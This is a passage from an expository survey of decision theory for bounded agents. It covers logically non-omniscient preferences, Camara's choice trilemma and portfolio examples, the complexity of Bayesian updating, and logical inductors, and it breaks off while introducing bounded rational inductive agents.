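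One can also limit an agent's memory instead of penalizing it for computation. A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that moves between them as signals arrive, and its current state is its only memory. Halpern and colleagues describe the economist Andrea Wilson's work on the best automaton for making a single decision after a long run of signals. This automaton responds only to the two most informative kinds of signal. Its states form a row, and it rarely leaves either end once it gets there, so the order of the evidence can again determine its decision.

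Halpern and colleagues studied a changing world. In each round, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a risky action worth 1 in good times and −1 in bad times. If it takes the risky action, it receives one of four signals about whether times are good or bad; otherwise it receives none. Their automaton moves up one state on the most favourable signal, moves down one on the least favourable, and ignores the other two. In the bottom state, it plays safe and occasionally tries the risky action again.

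With a 0.001 chance of change in each round, an agent that always knew the truth would average 0.5. An automaton with five internal states averaged more than 0.4, and one with two averaged more than 0.15. Halpern and colleagues also proved that the average approaches the optimum as the number of internal states grows, if changes become rare quickly enough. The automaton has no probabilities or utilities, and the researchers use them only to assess how well it does.

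### Surgery or radiation

Blume and colleagues use programs for a different purpose, to describe options. An agent may treat two descriptions differently even if an observer thinks they describe the same option. Their theory includes no penalty for computing.

The language starts with *primitive tests*, which are yes-or-no questions such as "is the bridge open?" Tests can be combined with "and" and "not". The language also has *primitive choices*, such as "take the bridge". If t is a test, and a and b are choices, then "if t then a else b" is also a choice. Such choices can be nested, as in "if the bridge is open then take the bridge, else if it is raining then wait, else take the ring road". A second version of the language adds lotteries between programs.

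Their main example is a 1982 experiment in which Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group read how many patients out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and another read how many would be dead.

| Patients out of 100 | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
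| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Of those who read the survival figures, 18 percent preferred radiation, compared with 44 percent of those who read the mortality figures. Each group saw only one description, but if the groups were otherwise alike, at least 26 percent of people would have chosen differently had they read the other description.

In the language of programs, the survival figures form one long test, t₁, and the mortality figures form another, t₂. Someone in the survival group compares "if t₁ then surgery else a" with "if t₁ then radiation else a", where a is any other choice. Someone in the mortality group makes the same comparison with t₂ in place of t₁. Nothing in the language makes "34 are alive" and "66 are dead" the same test, so a person can prefer surgery in the first comparison and radiation in the second.

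A person who sees the connection has what Blume and colleagues call a *theory*, a list of tests the person takes to be true whatever happens. If the theory includes "34 are alive exactly when 66 are dead" and the corresponding statements for the other figures, the person's preferences in the two comparisons have to match.

### The cancellation axiom

Blume and colleagues use an axiom called *cancellation* instead of independence or the sure-thing principle. It applies to two equally long lists of programs that, however the primitive tests turn out, lead to the same collection of primitive choices, counting repetitions. If the agent weakly prefers every program on the first list except the last to its counterpart on the second, it must weakly prefer the last program on the second list to the last one on the first. Otherwise, it would in effect rank a collection above itself.

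Here are two such lists for the robot:

| First list | Second list |
|---|---|
| If the bridge is open then bridge, else ring road | Bridge |
| If the bridge is open then ring road, else bridge | Ring road |

Whether the bridge is open or closed, one program in each list sends the robot to the bridge and the other sends it to the ring road. So if the robot weakly prefers the first program on the left to "bridge", it must weakly prefer "ring road" to the second program on the left. This is an instance of the sure-thing principle, and it is reasonable because both comparisons depend only on what the robot would rather do when the bridge is closed.

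Without tests, cancellation amounts to transitivity plus the trivial requirement that every option is at least as good as itself. Once tests are allowed, it is stronger than transitivity and the sure-thing principle combined. Suppose B/R means "bridge if open, otherwise ring road", and W means waiting at the depot. If the robot weakly prefers B/R to R/B, and R/W to W/R, cancellation requires it to weakly prefer B/W to W/B. Blume and colleagues construct a ranking of nine such options that is transitive and satisfies the sure-thing principle but breaks this rule.

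The rule holds for expected utility because each program's expected utility is the sum of one amount for "open" and another for "closed". Adding the first two inequalities and cancelling the terms common to both sides gives the third.

### States built from preferences

The main theorem of Blume and colleagues concerns an agent's preferences over some set of these programs. If the preferences are complete, they satisfy cancellation exactly when there are states, outcomes, one probability function and one utility function such that the agent ranks the programs by expected utility. The states can be the possible combinations of answers to the primitive tests. A robot whose only tests are whether the bridge is open and whether it is raining has four states.

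If the agent's preferences have gaps, a somewhat stronger form of cancellation yields a set of pairs, each with a probability function and a utility function. The agent weakly prefers one program to another when the first program's expected utility is at least as high as the second's under every pair, much as in the multi-utility theory of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok. The states may then also have to record the ways the agent could fill its gaps. The agent can therefore learn about its own preferences the way it learns about the bridge, by ruling out states.

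The preferences need to cover only the programs under consideration, unlike those of Savage's agent, but the theorem determines much less about the agent's probabilities and utilities. Suppose the robot ranks four options from best to worst: the prize, the prize if the bridge is open, the prize if the bridge is closed, and nothing. Any probability of "open" between one half and one fits this ranking, with any utilities that put the prize above nothing.

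The theorem also allows us to construct any outcomes that make the expected-utility calculations match the agent's choices. Blume and colleagues accept that talk of the agent's beliefs and desires makes sense here only if something outside the theory justifies the choice of outcomes.

### Leaving out the logic

So far, the agent is still logically omniscient, because cancellation makes it indifferent between programs that are logically equivalent. Consider two ways of writing a test:

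- (t₁ and t₂) or t₃
- not ((not t₁ and not t₃) or (not t₂ and not t₃))

These are true in exactly the same cases, so an agent that satisfies cancellation must value a bet on one as highly as the same bet on the other. Recognizing every such equivalence is NP-hard, like checking whether a formula can be true.

Blume and colleagues remove this demand by limiting the agent to a finite set of tests and allowing states that assign "true" and "false" to them in any combination, so that even a test and its negation can both be true. Each test, however complicated, is then a single unit, as in Garber's calculator. Cancellation must apply across these assignments instead of the logically possible ones, and the theorems still hold with essentially the same proofs.

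An observer can measure how far a patient is from seeing that two descriptions match by adding up the probabilities of the resulting states in which only one of "34 are alive" and "66 are dead" is true. But the theory doesn't explain McNeil's result, because it would fit equally well if the mortality figures had pushed people toward surgery.

The patients may also have understood the logic, since subtracting from 100 is easy. Someone can know that 90 survivors means 10 deaths and still find the deaths more vivid.

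Blume and colleagues take no position on whether failing to recognize equivalent descriptions is irrational. By their axioms, a patient who would choose surgery under one description and radiation under the other can be a perfect expected utility maximizer. If the patient is at fault, the fault lies in what the patient takes to be true, which the axioms don't constrain.

### Impossible states as part of the representation

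In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999), Barton Lipman had already shown how to derive impossible states from preferences. He imagines someone choosing between $100 and a box. According to a blackboard, the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1, and contains $200 otherwise. If the digit is not 1, a logically omniscient agent would take the box, but a person who can't calculate the digit might well take the $100.

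One could try to model this person by adding impossible states to Savage's framework from the start. Lipman sees three difficulties:

1. The agent would have to rank far more acts. For bets on the first 10,000 digits, he counts at least 100,000 states where only one is truly possible, and a separate state for every string of digits would bring the number to 10^10,000. It is odd to model a limited reasoner by giving it more to compare.
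2. It is unclear which impossible states to add. If someone knows how multiplication works but fails to see what 200 × 1 is, the model needs a state in which it is not 200, and it is hard to justify including so strange a state.
3. Savage's theory relies on preferences that are sensible after any piece of news. Suppose an agent learns that envelope A holds $10 more than B, B holds $10 more than C, and C holds $10 more than A. Nobody knows what a sensible preference would be after that.

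Lipman avoids these difficulties by starting with possible states and ordinary acts and asking only about preferences after consistent news. He then adds whatever impossible states the preferences require. If the agent prefers the $100, the model includes a state in which the box is empty. In *Logics for Nonomniscient Agents*, Lipman compares the agent's logic to its utility function, since both are part of a representation of its preferences.

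Lipman notes that this representation exists under very weak conditions. It therefore applies widely, but it rules out little behaviour and gives the agent little guidance about which errors to avoid. His model also covers only framing effects in which the agent fails to see that two statements are equivalent, so it excludes a patient who sees the equivalence and still reacts differently to them.

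### Instructions that leave something open

Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, extend the language of programs to the effects of actions. Their basic actions have the form do(φ), which means "make φ true". Raising the minimum wage to $15 is such an action. This description doesn't specify what happens to prices and jobs, and two policymakers may disagree about the action because they assume different effects.

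In Bjorndahl and Halpern's theory, do(φ) leads from each state to the closest state in which φ is true, and the agent's preferences determine which states count as close. Suppose a robot's instruction is "leave the parcel with a neighbour or in the porch". If the robot is indifferent between this and "leave the parcel with a neighbour" when it is raining, then leaving it with a neighbour counts as the closer possibility in the rain. Bjorndahl and Halpern add three axioms to cancellation. One of them implies that making φ true when it is already true is as good as doing nothing. They prove that if an agent's preferences are complete and satisfy all four axioms, the agent acts as if it first made every vague instruction definite and then maximized expected utility.

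This describes everyday instructions better than Savage's acts do, but it brings back much of what the earlier theories had removed. The agent has to rank every pair of actions, and because the theory uses classical logic, logically equivalent instructions count as interchangeable. For any two complete descriptions of the world, the agent's options must also include an instruction to make one or the other true. With twenty yes-or-no facts, there are about 550 billion such instructions.

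### Omniscience one level up

A critic could say that choosing programs still requires omniscience, now about the programs themselves. The agent in the prime-number bet no longer has to know whether the number is prime, but it has to hold coherent beliefs about how every available program would behave, and find the best one without effort. Halpern and Pass concede that calculating these probabilities "itself involves computation". In *Algorithmic Rationality*, they assume that agents already understand the costs of each machine, and they do not count the computation needed to work out which machine is best.

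These are large assumptions. Testing whether a single program is right about every number below 2⁴⁰ takes about 1.1 trillion runs, even though the bet concerns only one number. There are also more than 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits. Counting the computation needed to choose a program against the agent would bring back the regress that Savage feared.

Halpern and Pass reply that the model suits agents with enough experience to know, from experiment or theory, how the machines behave. A manufacturer that has tested its robots' software for months may know this, in which case their theory comes close to bounded optimality. A robot with one second to deal with an unfamiliar problem is much less likely to know it.

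Lipman instead argues that it makes no sense to ask how an agent manages a complex optimization if the optimization is only our way of representing what the agent does. Blume and colleagues can say the same, since they claim only that the agent's preferences fit certain probabilities and utilities. This answers the objection if the agent is only described as if it optimizes, but it doesn't give a builder a program to install. Halpern and Pass cannot use this reply as it stands, because they start from the agent's probabilities and utilities rather than deriving them from its preferences.

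The theory of Blume and colleagues requires less of a robot's builder than the other theories do. The robot needs preferences only over the programs it might use, can leave some pairs unranked, and need not know how its tests are logically related. Its preferences still have to satisfy cancellation for lists of any length. Checking this directly is slow, since two lists of ten programs, with four branches in each program, give 4²⁰, or about a trillion, combinations of branches to consider.

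The robot can avoid the check by calculating expected utilities, because any ranking by expected utility satisfies cancellation. If it treats its tests as statistically independent, the calculation is easy however many tests there are. For each branch of a program, it multiplies the probabilities together and then by the utility at the end, and it adds up the results. This robot complies with the axioms perfectly and with little computation, but it reasons badly. If it gives probability 0.5 to "34 are alive" and 0.5 to "66 are dead", it gives probability 0.5 to exactly one of them being true, even though that can't happen. The builder can correct this by adding the logical connections between the tests, but each connection increases the computation the robot needs to comply.

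## An investor with fifty assets: when obeying the axioms makes choices worse

The robot that treats its tests as independent satisfies the axioms with little computation, but only by ignoring how the tests are connected. The economist Modibo Camara proved in *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021) that agents with many related decisions often face a similar problem. If such an agent must choose quickly and its choices must fit some expected utility function, it has to ignore most of the connections between its decisions. For many aims, it can achieve far more if its choices fit no utility function.

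### A quadrillion portfolios

One of Camara's main examples is an investor with many assets. For each asset, the investor picks one of several options, each a lottery over the income from that asset. The lotteries may be correlated, so several assets can pay out in the same states of the world. If the investor's choice for one asset doesn't limit its choices for the others, the set of possible portfolios is a *product menu*.

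With 50 assets and two options for each, a list of 100 options describes the whole menu, but the menu contains 2⁵⁰ portfolios, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Suppose first that utility is *additively separable*, which means that it is a sum with one term for each asset:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + u₅₀(x₅₀).

The investor can then compare the two options for each asset separately, which takes 100 evaluations. If utility has no such form, the obvious method is to evaluate every portfolio. At a billion portfolios a second, that takes 13 days for 50 assets and about 40 trillion years for 100 assets.

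Camara models the investor as a Turing machine that reads the description of a menu and prints a choice. He calls the investor's choices *rational* if they maximize the expected value of one continuous utility function on every menu. This function need not reflect what the investor cares about. The choices are tractable if the machine always makes them in polynomial time. Both conditions apply to all product menus and all menus of two lotteries.

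### Why a fast investor has to be risk-neutral

Camara's first theorem assumes that no polynomial-time method exists for NP-hard problems, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. It also assumes that the investor's choices are *symmetric*, so that swapping the incomes from two assets makes no difference. Under these assumptions, choices can be rational and tractable only if the utility function is additively separable. The investor then chooses as if it decided about each asset separately, which economists call *narrow choice bracketing*.

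If an investor cares only about total income and its utility is additively separable across assets, an extra dollar from one asset must add the same utility whatever the other assets pay. Utility must therefore be linear in total income, which makes the investor risk-neutral. The square root of total income, a common model of risk aversion, violates this condition because the first dollar adds 1 to utility and the second adds only 0.41. The investor could instead maximize the sum √x₁ + √x₂ + …, which is tractable but treats dollars from different assets as different goods.

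People do bracket their choices. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Most people took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case.

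Bracketing does no harm to some risk-averse people. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) includes constant absolute risk aversion, in which wealth does not affect a person's attitude to a gamble, among the preferences that can lead to the same choices whether decisions are made separately or jointly. This holds if the gambles are independent but not if they are correlated. Two bets on heads in the same coin toss are riskier than one on heads and one on tails, although each bet looks the same in isolation. Camara's menus include correlated gambles, so bracketing is harmless there only under risk neutrality.

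### A logic puzzle disguised as a portfolio

Camara proves the theorem by showing that a fast investor with any other symmetric utility function could solve MAX 2-SAT, an NP-hard logic puzzle. The goal is to find an assignment of true and false to the variables that makes as many clauses as possible true, given a list of clauses such as "a or b" and "not a or c".

The simplest case is an investor who needs one payment of 1 to settle a bill and has no use for more, so that its utility is the largest single payment it receives. Take the clauses "a or b", "not a or c" and "not b or not c". Each clause becomes a state of the world with probability 1/3, and each letter becomes an asset with two options, "true" and "false". An option pays 1 in the states whose clauses it makes true:

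| Asset | "True" pays 1 in | "False" pays 1 in |
|---|---|---|
| a | state 1 | state 2 |
| b | state 1 | state 3 |
| c | state 2 | state 3 |

If the investor picks "true" for all three assets, it can settle the bill in states 1 and 2, so its expected utility is 2/3. If it picks "false" for b and "true" for the others, it can settle the bill in every state, so its expected utility is 1. Expected utility always equals the fraction of clauses that the matching assignment makes true, so the best portfolio solves the puzzle. Comparing the options for one asset at a time doesn't help, because every option pays 1 with probability 1/3.

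Other utility functions need more elaborate payments. If utility is the square of total income, two payments are worth 4 and one is worth 1, so a clause would count for more when both of its halves are true. Camara corrects this by splitting each state into three and adjusting the payments until a clause is worth 14/9 if either or both halves are true and 6/9 if neither is. For a symmetric utility function that is not additively separable, there are always two amounts a and b such that, with all other incomes fixed,

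u(a, a) + u(b, b) ≠ u(a, b) + u(b, a).

Any such difference is enough to encode either MAX 2-SAT or the equally hard puzzle of making as few clauses true as possible.

### Choosing a city before choosing snow boots

Without symmetry, a fast agent can take some connections between choices into account. Camara describes a person choosing where to live and how much to buy of many goods, such as gasoline and snow boots. The value of each good depends on the city but not on the other goods, so the person can find the best purchases for each city and then compare the cities. With two cities and 49 yes-or-no purchases, this takes 196 evaluations and one comparison of totals. Camara calls such methods *dynamic choice bracketing*.

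The condition that makes them work is called *Hadwiger separability*. It is defined using a graph with one dot for each decision. A line joins two dots unless, with all the other decisions held fixed, utility is the sum of one term for the first decision and one for the second. We can simplify the graph by deleting dots or by merging two joined dots into one that keeps the lines of both. The Hadwiger number is the size of the largest group of dots, all joined to each other, that we can produce this way. Utility is Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions.

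In the city example, every line leads to the city, so the number stays at 2 however many goods there are. For an investor with 50 assets who cares about the square root of total income, lines join every pair of dots from the start, so the number is 50.

Camara's second theorem is that rational and tractable choices always have a Hadwiger separable utility function. It relies on a stronger conjecture, the nonuniform exponential time hypothesis, which is roughly that solving logic puzzles with three-part clauses takes exponential time even if the machine gets a short hint prepared in advance for each puzzle size. A third theorem, the converse, needs no conjecture. If utility is Hadwiger separable and the agent can quickly compute the utility of any given outcome, then dynamic choice bracketing maximizes expected utility on every product menu in polynomial time, again allowing for hints.

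The converse does not extend to menus with a budget. If the assets have different prices and the investor can afford only some of them, even a risk-neutral investor faces the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

### Two out of three

An investor who wants the highest expected square root of total income therefore cannot always find the best portfolio quickly. It could pretend to have a simpler utility function and maximize that exactly, or it could keep its real objective and settle for a good approximation. Camara's fourth theorem compares these two approaches, assuming that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution even with hints of polynomial length.

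For many objectives, any method of choosing that is both tractable and rational in Camara's sense does badly on some menus, where its share of the best payoff falls toward zero as the number of decisions grows. Some tractable methods guarantee at least half of the best payoff on every product menu, but they are not rational. Camara's *choice trilemma* is that an agent can have any two of tractability, choices that fit a utility function, and a guaranteed share of the best payoff, but not all three.

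With 50 assets, the proof's menu uses 52 equally likely states. Each asset offers a *private* bet, which pays 1 in a state unique to that asset, and a *shared* bet, which pays 1 in states 51 and 52. An investor who considers each asset separately, and prefers more income to less, always takes the shared bet because it pays with probability 2/52 instead of 1/52. Since the shared bets all pay out together, the investor receives 50 in two states and nothing in the rest.

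The alternative is a *greedy algorithm*. It goes through the assets in order and picks whichever option most increases the expected square root of total income, given its earlier picks and assuming all later assets pay nothing. For the first asset, it takes the shared bet. For the second, another shared bet would raise the square root from 1 to 1.41 in two states, a total gain of 0.83. A private bet would raise it from 0 to 1 in one state, so the algorithm takes the private bet, and it does the same for the other 48 assets.

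| Method | Portfolio | Expected square root of income |
|---|---|---|
| Each asset separately | 50 shared bets | 2 × √50 / 52 = 0.27 |
| Greedy algorithm | 1 shared bet, 49 private bets | 51/52 = 0.98 |

The greedy portfolio happens to be the best one on this menu, and finding it takes only 100 evaluations. Deciding on each asset separately achieves 28 percent of the best payoff, and would achieve less than 3 percent with 5,000 assets. Dynamic bracketing does not avoid this problem. A drawing with a small Hadwiger number always contains a large group of dots with no lines between them, and one can build the same menu from the decisions those dots represent.

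Greed does not always find the best portfolio. Suppose the first asset offers a bet of 1 on heads or a bet of 0.99 on tails, and the second offers only a bet of 1 on heads. The greedy investor takes heads for the first asset and ends up with both bets on heads, which gives an expected square root of 0.71. Choosing tails would have given almost 1. The guarantee of one half holds whenever extra income never hurts and has diminishing returns:

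1. Imagine adding the best portfolio's income to the greedy portfolio's, one asset at a time.
2. When the greedy investor decided on an asset, it could have picked the best portfolio's option, and its actual pick added at least as much value.
3. With diminishing returns, the best portfolio's option adds no more value now than it would have added then. All these additions together are therefore worth no more than the greedy portfolio.
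4. The combined income is worth at most twice the greedy portfolio, and the best portfolio is worth no more than the combined income.

The algorithm violates the continuity axiom because it gives earlier decisions infinitely more weight than later ones. In the coin example, it gives up a nearly certain income for an extra 0.01 on the first asset. Camara also considers running both the greedy algorithm and any given tractable, rational method, then keeping the better portfolio. This combination never does worse than the rational method and sometimes does better, even though its choices fit no utility function.

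### Two routes and one error code

An agent that follows Savage's theory also has to revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule when it receives evidence, which can be intractable even for a single decision. Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that computing probabilities in belief networks is NP-hard. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is still NP-hard if every answer may be wrong by anything less than one half.

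The idea behind their result is simple. Suppose a program estimates, to within that error, the probability that the first letter of a logical formula is true, given that the whole formula is true. If the estimate is at least one half, the real probability is above 0, so the formula can still be made true with that letter set to "true". If the estimate is lower, the real probability is below 1, so the letter can be set to "false". Repeating this for each letter solves the puzzle. In 2011, Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij used results of this kind to argue that cognitive scientists cannot make Bayesian models of the mind tractable just by calling them approximations, and that the models also need restrictions on the problems they cover.

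*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu 2026) fixes the states, actions and utilities and varies only the evidence. Suppose the delivery robot receives an error code from a bridge sensor. It has the sensor's program but no table of how likely each code is when the bridge is open or closed. Liu proves that no polynomial-time method always finds the best action in such problems, unless one action is best in every state. The proof assumes only P ≠ PP, which is a weaker assumption than P ≠ NP.

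Accepting less than the best available value helps only if the robot accepts so little that it can ignore the sensor. Suppose the bridge is worth 1 if it is open and 0.2 if it is closed, and the ring road is worth 0.6 either way. By always taking the ring road, the robot gets at least 60 percent of the best available value after every code. Liu's theorem implies that, if P ≠ NP, no deterministic polynomial-time program can guarantee 61 percent, even when there are only two possible codes.

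Under a stronger assumption, a guarantee that has to hold only on average over the codes is also intractable above a certain level. But Liu finds an exception when the number of possible codes grows at most polynomially with the length of the sensor's program. The robot can then simulate the sensor many times, count how often each code appears in each state, and reach any fixed fraction of the best average below 100 percent, with any fixed level of confidence below certainty.

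### Can an observer tell?

Eleven years before Camara's theorems, Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*. They studied a shopper with a budget, who may face an intractable problem in maximizing a given utility function. They proved that if a record of purchases fits some utility function, it also fits one that the shopper could maximize in polynomial time. In a 2011 version of the paper, they wrote that computational constraints have "no empirical consequences for consumer choice theory".

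The two results are compatible. Echenique and colleagues can choose a convenient utility function because they explain only a finite record of purchases, which leaves open what the shopper would do with other budgets. Camara considers the investor's choices on every possible menu, and his menus contain risk. Suppose an investor already has a bet of 1 on heads and can add either another bet of 1 on heads or a bet of 0.99 on tails. If it takes tails, it gives up a little money to reduce its risk, and that one choice rules out every additively separable utility function that increases with income. If its choices are also symmetric and P ≠ NP, they cannot be both rational and tractable.

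A common defence of expected utility theory is that people only choose *as if* they maximized expected utility. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2019) calls this a false defence, because anyone whose choices always match the answers to an intractable problem has in effect solved it. This objection is right about choices across all menus, but it does not follow for a limited record of choices, which may have a much simpler explanation.

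### Does the greedy investor do anything wrong?

The menu with 52 states is extreme, since its shared bets always pay out together and at most one of its private bets pays out. Suppose instead that all the bets are independent and the better option for each of the 50 assets pays 1 with probability one half. An investor who decides separately expects a total of 25, and the expected square root of its income is about 4.99. No portfolio can do better than √25 = 5, so deciding separately loses at most about 0.25%. Good software can also find the exact optimum for many problems with only 50 yes-or-no decisions.

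Camara, in *Tractable Choice* (2023), answers the objection that his results concern only the worst cases. Suppose an algorithm solves 99 percent of problems in a minute but needs a year for the rest. A sensible person might stop it after a minute and, if it has no answer, pick something inferior. Camara agrees that this is reasonable, but the standard definition of rationality requires the best choice every time. He concludes that this definition needs to change, rather than that of tractability.

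A defender of the axioms could ask for consistency only on the menus the investor will face, much as Savage confined his theory to small worlds. For any finite list of menus, this is possible in principle, because a program can store the best choices in advance. Camara makes this point but objects that someone still has to justify prioritizing those menus over the others.

A better defence is that the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern are about preferences between two lotteries at a time. An investor who cares about the square root of total income can quickly compare any two portfolios on the 52-state menu by adding up 52 terms for each. Its preferences between pairs can satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Finding the best of a quadrillion portfolios is hard, and if the investor uses the greedy algorithm, it may choose a portfolio that it would reject in a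 direct comparison with another on the same menu. This breaks a further condition, that choices from large menus agree with preferences between pairs. Camara includes that condition in his definition of rationality, as economists usually do.

On this view, the greedy investor has coherent desires but searches incompletely. The trilemma is strong evidence against requiring a fast machine's choices to all fit one utility function, but much weaker evidence against requiring coherent preferences. It gives no reason to stop using expected utility as a standard, since Camara scores every method by the expected value of the investor's objective.

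The distinction matters to anyone who tests a trading program by checking whether its choices fit a utility function. A program could pass this test by considering each asset separately, but on the 52-state menu it would then earn 28 percent of what it could have earned. The greedy program might fail the test and still find the best portfolio.

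## Learners that price unproved claims: logical inductors and bounded rational inductive agents

Camara's investor has to choose from a menu immediately. A machine that answers one question after another can see how its earlier answers turned out, so its builder can require that it eventually stop repeating the same mistakes, rather than that it be coherent at every moment. Two theories turn this idea into exact conditions that a computer can meet, one for probabilities of mathematical claims and the other for choices.

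### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) provides the theory of probabilities. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and anyone may buy or sell shares at the current price. The reasoner publishes new prices every day, while a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proven sentences. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

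A *trader* is a rule that takes the prices so far and outputs what to buy and sell each day. Its holdings need a value before anyone knows which sentences are true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider every way of assigning "true" and "false" to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on the prover's list true. These assignments resemble the states that Hacking counted as possible for a person, and the prover rules out more of them as its list grows.

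A trader's possible gains and losses on a given day are those it would have under each truth assignment still open on that day. The trader *exploits* the market if, over time, its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. A *logical inductor* is a computable market that no efficient trader exploits. A trader is efficient if it computes its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

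Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the proof appears. After that, every share is worth $1 and each new one adds 50 cents of profit, so the trader exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and the trader spends $5 on ten shares in φ at 20 cents each and ten in ψ at 30 cents each. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining truth assignment.

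This criterion, unlike the textbook definition of a sure loss, distinguishes a robot that prices "odd" and "even" at 0.6 each from one that prices them at 0.5 each. Over an endless series of remote digits of pi, even a trader who knows nothing about pi can exploit the first robot. A trader can profit from the second only by predicting the digits. If no efficient trader can do that, the second robot's prices are safe, provided it corrects each one when the prover settles the digit.

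### How the algorithm sets its prices

A program can meet the criterion because it can work out what the traders are about to do before it publishes its prices.

1. The program lists all efficient traders by pairing every possible program with every polynomial time limit. A trader that misses its limit makes no trade that day. On day n, only the first n traders take part.
2. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any trade that could lose more than that. Since it can't know how much a trader needs to risk, it includes a copy of each trader for every whole number of dollars.
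3. It adds up all the trades, giving the copy of trader k with budget b the weight 2^−(k+b). The result is a single large trader, the "trading firm", which never risks more than $2 in total. If any efficient trader exploits the market, so does the firm.
4. It looks for prices at which the firm gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true. Over all days, the firm then gains less than $1, so it does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

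Suitable prices exist because the amount each trader buys or sells must change continuously with prices, without jumps. Suppose an optimist buys 2 × (0.9 − p) shares in a sentence at price p, and a pessimist buys 0.3 − p, where a negative number means selling. At a price of 0.7, the optimist buys 0.4 shares and the pessimist sells 0.4, so the firm's net trade is zero. If the firm would buy at every price below $1, the program sets the price at $1, where buying can't make money. To price many sentences at once, Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which implies that a continuous rule for adjusting the prices leaves at least one list of prices unchanged.

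Without continuity, some sentences would have no safe price. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, a trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above would make money at any price.

### What such a market has to learn

Most proofs about logical inductors show that if the market lacked some good property, an efficient trader could exploit it. For example, if the price of a sentence forever swung between less than 40 cents and more than 60 cents, a trader that never held more than one share could buy low and sell high, earning at least 20 cents per swing. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, so every price must converge. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices form a coherent probability function, which assigns 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence.

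Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties that they and earlier writers wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed logical inductors to satisfy only two of them, computability and resistance to efficient traders, and the other ten follow from those two.

A program can easily be right about theorems in the limit by pricing every sentence at $0 and changing the price to $1 when a proof appears. Logical inductors do better by learning from patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, and each run takes far longer than the last. For each input n, the sentence "the output on n is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down but slow to prove. If such sentences kept selling for less than 99 cents, a trader could buy one, wait for the proof, and use the payout to buy another, earning more than a cent each time. So for every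 large enough n, the price of the nth sentence is close to $1 by day n, even if its proof is centuries away. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

The market also learns how sentences are related. It may not be able to predict which of the three outputs the program will give on input n, but its prices for the three possibilities will eventually add up to about $1. If a series of claims looks random to every efficient trader, the market learns to price each claim at the frequency with which such claims are true. So if the digits of pi really are hard to predict, the price of "this remote digit of pi is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

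Logical inductors are also calibrated, in a limited sense. Among the sentences they price at about 80 cents, about 80 percent are true in the long run, provided that this frequency settles down. It may not settle if, for example, the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one remote digit of pi decides whether a whole block is true or false. A price of 50 cents is sensible for every sentence, but after a block of a billion true sentences, nearly everything the market has priced at 50 cents has been true. When the frequency doesn't settle, the theorem guarantees only that it keeps returning close to the price.

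### How long one might have to wait

The algorithm has no definite running time, because that depends on the order in which it lists traders and tries prices. The proof uses brute force, testing one list of prices after another until one works. With 20 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible lists. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A builder could make a faster market possible by allowing only traders that meet a stricter time limit, but that market would learn fewer patterns.

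Even with a faster algorithm, a user could not calculate how long to wait for a good answer. Suppose a program could name, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. One could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while watching its price. If the sentence is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem settles below $1, so for a small enough margin, the price would fall outside it at some point after the named day. Together, the two checks would decide whether any sentence is a theorem, and no method can do that for arithmetic.

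A logical inductor can also have absurd prices for its first billion days, because changing the prices on finitely many days does not affect whether a market meets the criterion. This weakens logical induction as a requirement on a machine. The requirement satisfies "ought implies can", since a computer can comply with it. But any finite record of prices is compatible with compliance, so no inspector could show from a machine's past prices that it had violated the requirement.

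### Promises and tests

A logical inductor's prices still have to be turned into decisions. A builder might have the robot maximize expected utility, using the prices as probabilities. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, this fails because it runs into difficulties with claims about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Their theory avoids such claims by considering only the rewards the agent actually receives.

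In each round, their agent chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it. The agent is a *bounded rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

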